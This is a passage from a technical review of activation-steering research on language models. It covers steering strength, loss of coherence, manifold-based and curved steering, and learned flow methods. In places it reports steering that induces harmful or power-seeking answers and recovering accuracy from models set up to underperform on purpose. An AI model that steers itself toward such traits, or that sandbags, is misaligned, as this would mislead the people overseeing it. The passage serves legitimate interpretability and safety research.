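The later layers may absorb a weak push, so researchers often raise the steering strength until the behaviour changes, but a strong enough push also ruins the text. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers added difference-of-means vectors at layers 0 to 15 while Qwen3.5-27B answered 313 prompts. At strength 1, all 313 answers passed a coherence test, but only one was also harmful. The number of coherent answers fell to 63 at strength 3, and to 4 at strength 5. A count of answers that were both harmful and coherent would therefore be very low at strengths 1 and 5, although the model was working normally at strength 1 and had broken down at strength 5. Researchers need to measure coherence and harmfulness separately to tell these cases apart.

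### Preference and utility from two losses

Xu and colleagues calculate both measures from a matched pair of answers to the same question. One answer, Aₚ, expresses the target concept, and the other, Aₙ, expresses its opposite. The loss on each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it:

Lₚ = −log P(Aₚ)

Lₙ = −log P(Aₙ)

They assume that each probability is the product of two independent parts. If u is the probability of a valid answer and π is the probability of leaning towards the concept, then

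P(Aₚ) = u·π

P(Aₙ) = u·(1 − π)

Dividing one equation by the other removes u and gives the preference log-odds:

log(π / (1 − π)) = log P(Aₚ) − log P(Aₙ) = Lₙ − Lₚ

Adding the equations removes π, so u is the sum of the two probabilities, and the utility log-odds are

log(u / (1 − u)) = log[(e^(−Lₚ) + e^(−Lₙ)) / (1 − e^(−Lₚ) − e^(−Lₙ))]

Suppose a model gives a favourable restaurant review a probability of 6% and the matching unfavourable one 2%. The preference log-odds are log 3, or 1.10, and the utility log-odds are log(0.08/0.92), or −2.44. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, the preference log-odds rise to 2.20 and the utility log-odds fall to −4.60. The favourable review is now more likely relative to the unfavourable one, but both are less likely than before.

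This measure of utility counts only the two listed answers, so a model that switched to a different, equally good review would lose utility. Long answers also have tiny probabilities, so Xu and colleagues sometimes divide each loss by the answer's length. The two terms are then no longer probabilities of separate answers, and if they add up to more than 1, the utility log-odds are undefined. Grading the text the model writes is therefore a necessary second check.

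### The shape of the two curves

Xu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 14. They used yes-or-no questions about psychopathy, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark in which a language model grades steered text.

The preference log-odds typically changed almost linearly with steering strength near zero, then curved, and flattened out at large strengths. Utility was highest near zero, declined as steering grew stronger in either direction, and eventually levelled off too.

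Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, had already studied the straight part. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, gave it up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona such as a psychopath, and steered it towards the persona at layer 12. Their model of the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

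log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−c)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other four letters are fitted constants. Its predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated very closely with the model's behaviour (r = 0.98).

When the log-odds rise in a straight line with steering strength, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. With a = 2, b = −3 and no examples, the probability of the persona's answer is 5% at strength 0, 27% at strength 1, 73% at strength 2 and 95% at strength 3. Behaviour can therefore seem to switch suddenly even though the log-odds change steadily. A push that carries the activation into another basin could also cause a sudden switch, so the S-shape alone cannot identify the cause.

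The S-shape held for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for two nihilistic personas. Beyond those ranges, the probability of the persona's answer drifted to 0.5, even after many examples. An average of 0.5 could come from random guessing or from giving the same answer to every statement, since "yes" fits the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half.

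### Validity decay

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues turn their assumption that later layers decode activations less reliably far from the manifold into a number between 0 and 1, which they call validity. For positive strengths they model it as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₊ is the strength at which the straight path of steering meets the manifold, L sets how far the push can go beyond that point before validity drops much, and p sets how steeply it drops further out. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The preference log-odds are then

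(αm + β)·D(m) + b

where α is the effect of the push on preference, β is the baseline preference and b is an offset. The formula for utility has the same form without the αm term, because they assume that the steering direction has almost no direct effect on utility.

Setting β and b to 0, α to 1, m₊ to 1, L to 4 and p to 1 gives an illustrative case:

| Strength m | Validity D(m) | Preference term m·D(m) |
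|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.24 | 0.72 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.53 |

Validity starts to fall after m = 1, but preference keeps rising until about m = 2.24, because up to that point the push grows faster than validity shrinks. Choosing the strength that maximizes preference therefore sacrifices some utility. At m = 9, the push is four times as long as at the peak but has only a third of the effect.

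In this example, validity is lower without steering than at m = 1. Xu and colleagues found that utility sometimes rose slightly when they moved away from zero steering, and they suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold. This fits the formula, but not their separate assumption that validity declines as the push grows in either direction.

### What the fitted curves can prove

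The formulas fit the measured curves closely. R², the share of variance a fitted curve explains, was mostly above 0.95 for preference, with a low of 0.83. For utility, it was at least 0.96. However, Xu and colleagues never measured the distance to the manifold. D(m) is a function of steering strength, and they assumed that it is linked to distance.

The formula is also flexible, with nine constants for preference and eight for utility. At large strengths, m·D(m) scales as m^(1−2p), so p alone determines whether the curve returns to its offset, levels off or keeps rising. The formula would fit many smooth curves well, whatever caused them.

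A harder test is to fit the constants on one set of examples and predict the curves for another. In this test, the average R² for steering vectors over the three tasks ranged from 0.53 to 0.88 for preference and from 0.78 to 0.99 for utility. Difference-of-means steering on Gemma's psychopathy questions scored −0.14 for preference, so a flat line at the average would have predicted better. For steering vectors, the utility curve carries over to new examples fairly well and depends less on the examples than the preference curve does.

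Xu and colleagues found the same shapes when they scaled changes to the model's weights instead of a steering vector. They tested direct changes to one weight matrix and low-rank adaptation, which adds a small trained update to the matrix. Scaling a weight change ΔW by m adds m·ΔW·h to the layer's output, where h is the layer's input, so it could also push activations off the manifold. The result fits their theory, but a shape that appears across these methods could also have a more general cause. Some of the curves for weight changes predicted new examples very badly, with an R² as low as −12.03.

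### Breakdown without a manifold

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive similar curves without mentioning a manifold. In their simplified model, steering adds a fixed amount to each token's score per unit of strength, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. They assume that training has made the model's predictions match its data perfectly, so its average loss is at its minimum and any change to its predictions raises it. They prove that, for small strengths, this increase is proportional to the square of the strength. Utility would therefore peak at zero strength even if every steered activation were natural.

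Because of the softmax, a relevant word's probability can also rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. Suppose the model gives "plain" a probability of 90%, "good" 9% and "superb" 1% before a noun, and each unit of steering raises the score of "good" by 1 and "superb" by 2. At strength 2, the three probabilities are 43%, 31% and 26%. At strength 4, they are 3%, 14% and 84%. "Good" fits the concept, but it loses probability to "superb", whose score rises faster. In a longer text, the same process would concentrate the model's choices on a few words.

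In a real transformer, the rescaling step before the output explains the flat ends of the curves. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the steering strength grows without limit, the output scores approach those the steering vector would produce alone, whatever the prompt. The losses on any fixed pair of answers therefore level off, and so do preference and utility. A model in this state would average 0.5 on Bigelow and colleagues' questions, because its preference between "yes" and "no" would be the same for every statement.

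Tests on eleven models confirmed that the loss on ordinary text was U-shaped at steering strengths near zero and flat at large strengths. At strength 200, steering towards joy put words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens. How often the concept appeared in the generated text mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but in some cases it did not, because a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the output degenerated.

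This account does not refute the manifold theory. The mathematical model assumes that each context expresses a single concept, and it has no later layers that could process an activation incorrectly. The proof about real transformers covers only the limit of very strong steering. At intermediate strengths, such errors in later layers could still explain how quickly coherence collapses. But the peak near zero and the flat ends are weak evidence for a manifold, because both have simpler explanations.

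Separating the two theories requires measuring distance as well as strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) partly does this by tracking the loss of the output and the distance to a target at layer 32 of Qwen3.6-27B, though that distance is not the same as the distance to the nearest natural activation. Under uniform steering, the loss rose with strength, consistent with lower coherence ratings, while more selective methods shifted activations in a more controlled way.

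### Direction or length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Methods such as *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates the activation within a plane, can change the direction alone. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested which change causes the damage. They steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters towards truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxic text, intervening three quarters of the way through each model's layers.

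They first checked whether a concept is stored in the direction of the activations or in their length. For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe distinguished positive from negative film reviews in one dataset with 92.5% accuracy using the full activations, 92.4% after rescaling them all to the same length, and 53.4% using the length alone. The other models and concepts showed the same pattern, so the information about these concepts is almost entirely in the direction.

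They then rotated each activation until its cosine similarity with the concept direction reached a target value. In one condition they kept the vector's original length, and in another they made it 20% longer. The table shows the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text divided by the unsteered model's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a ratio of 2 means the steered model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among twice as many equally likely tokens. The gain is the improvement on the steered task in percentage points.

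| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, same length | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Gain, same length | Gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

Most of the damage comes from turning the activation. At the original length, going from a cosine of 0.3 to 0.5 added less than one point to the gain but raised perplexity almost fivefold. Going on to 0.7 raised perplexity another 19-fold and halved the gain. At 0.7, the extra length reduced the damage by a factor of 1.8 and lowered perplexity in all 70 test runs. So keeping an activation at its natural length doesn't necessarily make steering safer.

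Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong turn at fixed length leaves too little room for other information. If an activation of length 1 has no component along the concept, turning it until its cosine with the concept is 0.7 shrinks the rest of it to length 0.71, while the longer version keeps 0.86. But both versions point the same way, so after the usual rescaling the next layer receives the same input from each. When that layer's output is added back, it turns the longer vector less. Extra length may therefore help by limiting the influence of later layers that process the activation incorrectly. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

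In a smaller test, they kept the activation's length and its cosine with the concept fixed and turned the rest of it by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity rose by about 22%. Turns towards principal components raised it by 32–43%, compared with 15–21% for random directions. Random turns should have done more harm if the damage depended on distance outside the flat subspace. Each group had only two completed cases, but the result fits the idea that later layers are insensitive to many random directions and depend on those along which activations normally vary.

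### Fluency and repetition

Perplexity on Wikipedia text measures how badly steering disturbs ordinary prediction, not how well the model writes. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) examined text generated by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They steered the models with sparse-autoencoder features to make the output less toxic or more fearful or sad. They measured each text's score on a classifier for the target behaviour, its perplexity under GPT-2, and the share of its three-word and four-word sequences that recurred. The repetition score matters because looping text is easy to predict and can have low perplexity.

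As steering strength rose, its effect on behaviour grew and then levelled off. Perplexity stayed stable at first, then climbed sharply, as did repetition. Past a certain point, more strength barely changed behaviour further but made the text much less fluent. The best strengths were 2 to 2.5 for Llama and 30 to 35 for Gemma, so a steering strength means little without the model and vector it applies to.

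The text can deteriorate before the collapse. The unsteered model continued the prompt "Keep in mind this" with a programming tutorial. When steered towards fear at the chosen strength, the model wrote about a dark hiking trail and a bear attack, and ended with "But I don still coming back into the forest every day." The classifier gave this text a 0.98 probability of fear. It detects the emotion but not the broken grammar, so a high score for the target behaviour doesn't show that the text is sound.

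Eshraghi and colleagues also tested steering only a random fraction of tokens. On Llama, steering half of them kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity, and steering 70% kept over 75% of the gains in fear and sadness. In the Gemma toxicity tests where they measured fluency, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered. This fits the earlier expectation that occasional pushes disrupt a model less than constant ones. But the gains in fluency are averages, and individual outputs can still be garbled. In the forest example, the version with half its tokens steered also scored 0.98 for fear and contained the phrase "something I going to tell me going to be okay".

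In one Gemma test, three safeguards together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by roughly two thirds. One restored the activation's original length, another limited its component along the steering direction, and the third penalised repeated tokens during generation. Eshraghi and colleagues credit the improvement to keeping activations on the natural manifold. However, the repetition penalty does not act on activations, and the test switched all three safeguards on or off together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from staying on the manifold.

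### Training a vector to protect utility

Xu and colleagues also use their two measures to train better interventions. Their method, SPLIT, minimises

λₚLₚ + λₙLₙ + γ·max(0, θ − (Lₙ − Lₚ))

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term adds a penalty when the preference log-odds are below a margin θ. If θ is 3 and the log-odds are 1, the penalty is 2γ. At 3 or above, the penalty is zero, so the loss does not reward raising preference further at the expense of utility.

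On the *AxBench* concepts, a judge scored each text from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which one low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 0, for example, give 0 instead of 1.33. With steering vectors on Gemma, SPLIT averaged 1.65, the best earlier training method 1.56, and difference of means 1.06. On Qwen, SPLIT and the best earlier training method almost tied, at 1.65 and 1.64, and difference of means averaged 1.00.

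All these methods add one vector at the same layer, so the choice of vector strongly affects the trade-off. SPLIT's advantage over other trained vectors is small and was measured on only eight test questions per concept. SPLIT's formula includes no measure of distance from the manifold, so its success does not show that it keeps activations on the manifold.

### Reliability across prompts and concepts

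The effect of steering varies widely between prompts, which average curves don't show. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. On average, steering raised the score of the desired answer relative to the other one. But it lowered that relative score for about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

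Changing the prompts used to compute the vector did not solve the problem. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but the vectors worked about equally well and tended to do well or badly on the same behaviours. A better predictor of how well steering worked was how closely the activation differences for individual examples agreed in direction. Suppose the difference between the desired and undesired answers is (3, 0) for one question and (−1, 0) for another. The average is (1, 0), which pushes activations for the second question the wrong way, and raising the strength pushes them further in that direction.

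*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is a plausible reading of the scattered differences, but both studies used the same older 7-billion-parameter model and multiple-choice questions. Neither tested whether a curved path would steer the model correctly on the questions where steering failed.

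Results also differ greatly between targets in open-ended tests. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered text towards six levels of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to classify learning goals. On the 0-to-2 scale, its method scored 1.40 for "evaluate", 0.76 for "create" and below 0.51 for "remember". Every method it tested did badly on "remember", which requires the model to respond without its usual elaboration. The ranking of methods is also unsettled. *AxBench* reported that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can perform better.

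The best steering strength also varies. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt, and Bigelow and colleagues found that the narcissism persona could be steered more strongly than the others before behaviour broke down. Setting the strength separately for each token, as the basin-seeking method does, can help, but only if the vector points in the right direction.

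## Whether following the curve of natural activations keeps behaviour coherent

Wurgaft and colleagues, who found that a model's activations for the days of the week lie around a loop, also compared straight and curved paths between the same endpoints. This comparison is needed to test the first prediction from the animal evidence, that interventions along the natural set change behaviour gradually and coherently.

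### A path around the week

The team gave Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", one for each combination of seven starting days and one to seven added days. They recorded the residual stream at the last token after layer 28 of 32, then took four steps:

1. Reduce the activations to at most 64 dimensions with principal component analysis.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one point per day.
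3. Fit a closed spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the seven points.
4. Place 50 points along the curve between two days. At each point, overwrite a question's activation with that point and record the probability the model gives to each day and to all other words.

For straight steering, they placed the 50 points on the line between the two averages instead.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are then 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.22 from the centre. That midpoint is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, which is almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87). The arc from Monday to Thursday passes through both Tuesday and Wednesday.

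Steering along the curve moved probability in the model's answers from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, which the team calls "teleportation". Near the line's midpoint, unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account from the interpretability company behind the study, adds that straight steering works when the concept lies on a straight line.

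To measure how natural the outputs were, the team fitted a second curve to the model's probabilities without any intervention. They measured the gap between an output p and a point q on this curve as

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

The gap is zero when p and q are identical. Suppose a natural answer puts 80% on the right day and 10% on each neighbour. If an output is split evenly between Monday and Thursday, the gap between it and the closest of the seven natural answers is 0.46. The output energy of a path is the sum of the gaps between each of its 50 outputs and the nearest point on the curve.

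The team repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages. The correlations in the table compare distances between activations with distances along the curve of natural outputs.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 7 | 12 | 24 | 91 |
| Correlation, measured along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation, measured in a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
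| Output energy, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Output energy, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

Straight paths had about 2.8 times the output energy of curved ones. But these energies are totals over 50 points, so the absolute difference is small for weekdays. A path would have an energy of 0.93 if two of its outputs were even splits between Monday and Thursday and the other 48 were perfectly natural. The average includes pairs of neighbouring days, where the straight line stays close to the curve, so straight paths between distant days probably have higher energy.

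### Off the curve but inside the flat subspace

For weekdays, the straight path stays inside the flat subspace. The 49 activations span at most 48 dimensions around their average, so the reduced space contains all of them and every line between their averages. By the monkey experiments' definition, the whole path would count as within-manifold, so a test based on a flat subspace would miss the cause of the teleportation.

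The length of the push doesn't explain the difference either. On the imaginary circle, the point halfway along the arc is 1.25 from Monday, compared with 0.97 for the point halfway along the line. The curved path moves the activation further from its starting point but still gives the more natural output.

Straight steering also overwrote the whole activation, while curved steering overwrote only the reduced dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This could explain some of curved steering's advantage. It shouldn't matter for weekdays or letters, whose 49 and 48 prompts leave nothing outside the reduced space to preserve. The straight path had 2.7 and 2.9 times the energy of the curved one on those tasks, compared with 3.0 for months and 2.6 for ages, so the difference in what was overwritten is probably not the main cause.

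Both paths also end at the same day, so a researcher who only wants the answer "Thursday" can insert Thursday's average activation directly. The curve matters when the researcher wants an intermediate value or control over how far the answer moves. The team did not push activations past the endpoint, where strong steering often ruins the text. Only four layers followed the intervention, so the experiment also provides little evidence about steering in the middle of the model, where more of the remaining layers could absorb a push.

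### From behaviour back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of natural outputs, then used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The search began on the straight line and could change 32 of the reduced dimensions.

The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. The team measured the match with R², where 1 is a perfect match. For weekdays, the optimised path scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The scores were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. The model's outputs therefore contain information about the shape of its activations, although the match is loose for ages.

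However, unnatural activations can also produce natural outputs. In the experiments on months, letters and ages, the team penalised activations whose length strayed from that of the endpoints, to keep the optimiser out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". Without that penalty, the search might have found very long activations that gave the right probabilities. The agreement between the two curves therefore depends partly on the penalty.

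The team describes the straight, curved and optimised paths as shortest routes under three definitions of distance. Ordinary distance gives the straight line. In the *density geometry*, a step costs more where natural activations are rare:

cost of a step = length / √(α × density + β)

Suppose α is 0.99, β is 0.01, and the density is 1 on the circle of weekdays and 0 elsewhere. A step along the circle then counts as its actual length, and a step off the circle counts as ten times its length. The arc from Monday to Thursday counts as 2.69 and the straight line as 19.5, although the line is only 1.95 long, so the shortest route follows the arc.

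The *pullback geometry* measures a step by how much it changes the output. If J is the matrix that converts a small change Δ in the activation into a change in the output, then in the simplest case

cost² = ‖JΔ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²

where ε is a small constant. A step in the null space of J costs almost nothing, however far it takes the activation from natural ones. The density and pullback geometries can therefore disagree in principle, and the experiments, which approximate their shortest routes with the spline and the optimiser, show that they roughly agree on these four tasks.

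### Word grids and a moving car

A curve has one coordinate, but many concepts vary in several ways at once. To test such a case, the team placed 25 unrelated nouns on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a 2,048-word sequence in which each word was a neighbour on the grid of the one before. The model learned from the prompt alone which words could come next, and its activations formed a domed sheet that resembled the grid.

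Moving along one axis of a surface fitted to these activations changed the predicted vertical position but barely changed the horizontal one, and moving along the other axis did the reverse. Straight paths again jumped between the endpoints. Distances along the surface correlated at 0.99 with distances in behaviour, compared with 0.90 for straight distances. On a larger cylinder of 81 words, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

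A second coordinate can represent uncertainty. On questions that added as many as 20 days, Llama 3.1 70B's answers became less certain as the number grew, and its activations formed a stack of weekday circles. Steering around one circle kept the days in order at that circle's level of uncertainty, at least for additions of up to 15 days.

The last test used a small network trained to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley. Steering along a curve fitted to the network's activations moved the car smoothly uphill. When steering followed the straight path, the car became blurred or had no clear position, then jumped to the endpoint.

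The images are better evidence in this test than the correlations (0.99 along the curve and 0.06 in a straight line), because the trained network produced the images itself. The team calculated the "behaviour" used in the correlations from each activation's distance to points on the activation curve, so it was bound to follow the curve to some extent.

### Keeping a second property fixed

Even when the output stays readable, pushing activations in a straight line can change something the researcher meant to leave alone. *The Shape of Beliefs* measured this in Llama 3.2 1B, which has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. When the model was given about 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, its predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. The activations for averages from 300 to 700 lay along one curve, and those for different spreads lay along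 another.

The team tried to steer the model from an average of 300 to an average of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Pushing activations in a straight line towards 700 produced the right average but a much larger spread. For comparison, an even mixture of the bell curves centred on 300 and 700 would also average 500, with a standard deviation of 224. Following a spline through the intermediate activations kept the spread close to 100.

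The model also produces wide predictions without being pushed, when the evidence changes. In another experiment, the team gave it 1,000 numbers averaging 300, then switched to numbers averaging 700. The predicted average adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to settle. The straight push may therefore have moved the model into a natural state of uncertainty rather than a meaningless state, but the study did not directly compare the activations from the push with those from the switch.

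The team also tried steering without following the activation curve. They trained a linear classifier for each average and gradually changed the push to match the classifier for the next value. This kept the spread steady only between 300 and about 500. A classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 also became less accurate on more distant values, which is further evidence that no single direction represents the average across the whole range.

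Adding the curve for averages to the curve for spreads did not reproduce the activations for other combinations of average and spread. To control both, a researcher would have to map the whole surface. With ten values of each property, that means mapping 100 combinations instead of 20 points on two curves, and each further property with ten values multiplies the number of combinations by ten.

### Curved pushes without a known curve

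Weekdays and ages come in a known order, so a researcher can average the activations for each value and connect the averages into a curve. Refusal and humour have no such list of values. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) instead learn a curved push from two sets of activations, one with the behaviour and one without.

Their method uses polynomial kernel principal component analysis, which in effect gives each activation extra coordinates for the squares and products of its original ones. The method finds the main directions in this larger space and takes a straight step there. Once translated back to the original space, the step can bend, and its length and direction can depend on where the activation began. The method then adds back whatever part of the original activation the translation lost.

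The team tested Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini (just under 4 billion parameters). The first four rows of the table show the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability that the model chooses the answer matching the behaviour. The last four show the rise in the score, out of 100, that a language-model judge gave open-ended answers for the trait.

| | Phi, straight | Phi, curved | Llama, straight | Llama, curved |
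|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering had a larger effect than straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but in only three of the eight open-ended ones. On Llama, it produced less than a third as much rudeness as straight steering. These scores measure preference, not utility, so they don't show whether either method kept the text coherent.

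Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature, but their evidence for this is weak. They trained small networks to compress the activations and rebuild them. They then divided the length of the shortest route, measured through the rebuilt activations, by the length of the straight line in the compressed space, and took ratios well above 1 as a sign of curvature. But a network that doubled every length when rebuilding would give a ratio of 2 even for perfectly flat data.

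Another test used artificial data on spheres with adjustable curvature. Straight steering did about as well as curved steering at low curvature and much worse at high curvature. The radius was 10 divided by the curvature, so a push of length 5 was one twentieth of the radius at the lowest curvature and ten times the radius at the highest. Straight steering may have done worse at high curvature partly because the pushes were so large relative to the data.

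Adapting each push could alone explain some of the gains. When the team divided the activations for one behaviour into clusters, the best straight direction for each cluster differed considerably from the overall one. Steering each cluster along its own straight direction would test whether following the curve adds anything beyond adapting the push.

### A flat "manifold" that corrects only some steps

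Some methods that refer to a manifold do not use a curve at all. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, aim to correct a model when its reasoning begins to go wrong. They collect right and wrong solutions to the same problems and find a flat subspace of directions along which an attention head's output differs between them. If a is the head's output, μ is its average over correct solutions, and the rows of B span the subspace, the correction is

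a′ = a − αBᵀB(a − μ)

The method applies the correction only if the length of the part of a − μ inside the subspace exceeds a threshold. Suppose the subspace has one direction, the average along it is 2, and the threshold is 3. An output at 4 stays where it is. With α = 1, an output at 6 moves back to 2, and everything outside the subspace stays the same.

On 500 mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.0%, and perplexity hardly changed (1.229 to 1.227). The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy overlap (42.8–51.6% and 48.6–57.4%). The 53.0% is also the best result among six settings tested on those same problems. Two settings reached it, and the other four scored between 49.2% and 50.2%. Accuracy rose less on easier school problems, from 86.0% to 86.7%.

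This is modest evidence that leaving most steps alone helps preserve ordinary text. It doesn't show that activations should follow a curve, because the correction is a straight move within a flat subspace.

### Learned flows

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, let a network learn the whole path. Given an activation h, a description of the concept c and a time t, the network outputs a velocity v. The method takes N steps:

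hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N)·v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

The total time T takes the place of steering strength. If v were the same vector at every step, this would be ordinary steering with strength T. Because v can change after each step, the path can bend and can differ from token to token.

The team trained the network to make the language model write text that expresses each of about 16,000 concepts. Nothing in the training explicitly kept activations close to natural ones. They tested it on 100 concepts it had not seen, using the *AxBench* score, which runs from 0 to 2. On Gemma 2 2B, it scored 1.015, compared with 0.762 for asking for the concept in the prompt. On the 9-billion-parameter version, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091. Difference-of-means steering, which had training examples for each concept it was tested on, scored 0.178 and 0.322 on the two models.

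Jin and colleagues inspected the learned paths in a ten-step version and found that the paths began in a direction shared by many concepts, then bent towards a region specific to one concept. At larger values of T, early steps had a cosine similarity below 0.25 with late steps, while late steps had a similarity above 0.7 with one another. In the three-step version, the total pushes at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29. Cutting the steps from three to one lowered the score on Gemma 2 2B from 1.015 to 0.837.

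The team concludes that effective steering needs curved, multi-step paths. But the language model's later layers receive only the final activation, so a straight push to the same endpoint would give exactly the same text. The bends therefore show how the small network calculates a suitable push, not that intermediate states have to be natural. The extra steps also give this network more computation, and it has far more capacity than a single steering vector, with about 98 million parameters for the smaller model.

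The method worked across a wide range of strengths, while several simpler methods collapsed as their strength increased. It still had a trade-off between concept score and fluency. At T = 4, twice the longest time used in training, the smaller model's concept score reached 1.33, but its fluency was only 0.85 out of 2. The results show that a flexible intervention can keep open-ended text coherent, but they don't show that it does so by staying on the manifold, because the study did not measure how far the final activations were from natural ones.

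### Behaviour that the natural data lack

A researcher can't fit a curve to activations for a behaviour that the model never shows. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) addresses this problem in models set up to answer badly on purpose. Its method starts from a few correct answers and calculates a shared push that would make the model prefer them. With 40 labelled questions, average accuracy on a multiple-choice science test rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 92% for the same models answering honestly.

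The resulting directions were nearly at right angles to those computed from honest activations, with a median absolute cosine similarity of 0.05. In two of the six cases, the new direction worked where the one from honest activations failed. Control therefore doesn't depend on following the direction found in natural data. However, Tan and colleagues measured the choice among four answer letters, which is much easier to control than the writing of a coherent paragraph.

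Curve-following has not yet passed that harder test. Wurgaft and colleagues studied concepts whose values appear directly as the next word, and they list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the cases still to test. Their method also replaces the edited part of the activation with a point built from averages. This is harmless when the model only has to name a day. In a long answer, the activation may also carry the topic, the grammar of the sentence and the next step of an argument, and overwriting it at every token could erase them. A practical version would have to find the coordinate for the concept, move it along the curve and leave the rest of the activation intact.

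Staying close to natural activations could also block behaviour that is new but wanted. For example, someone might want the model to give Monday and Thursday equal probability because a meeting could fall on either day. No point on the weekday curve represents that answer, because it contains only answers centred on one day and its neighbours. In the video model, when the target outputs followed a shortcut away from natural behaviour, the optimiser could produce them only by leaving the activation curve.

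However, the set of natural activations is not fixed. The model had no word grid until the prompt introduced one, yet the activations formed a surface that the team could steer along. For some new behaviours, suitable examples in the prompt might produce the activations needed to fit a curve. For example, a prompt that explained the uncertainty about the meeting might lead the model to split its answer between Monday and Thursday, and activations from such prompts could extend the weekday curve into a surface that includes the split.

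## Whether a language model can adapt to an intervention

Unlike the monkey experiments, most steering experiments do not test learning. A few studies give a language model the chance to adapt during a single answer, from labelled examples in a prompt, or through further training.

### Returning to the task in mid-answer

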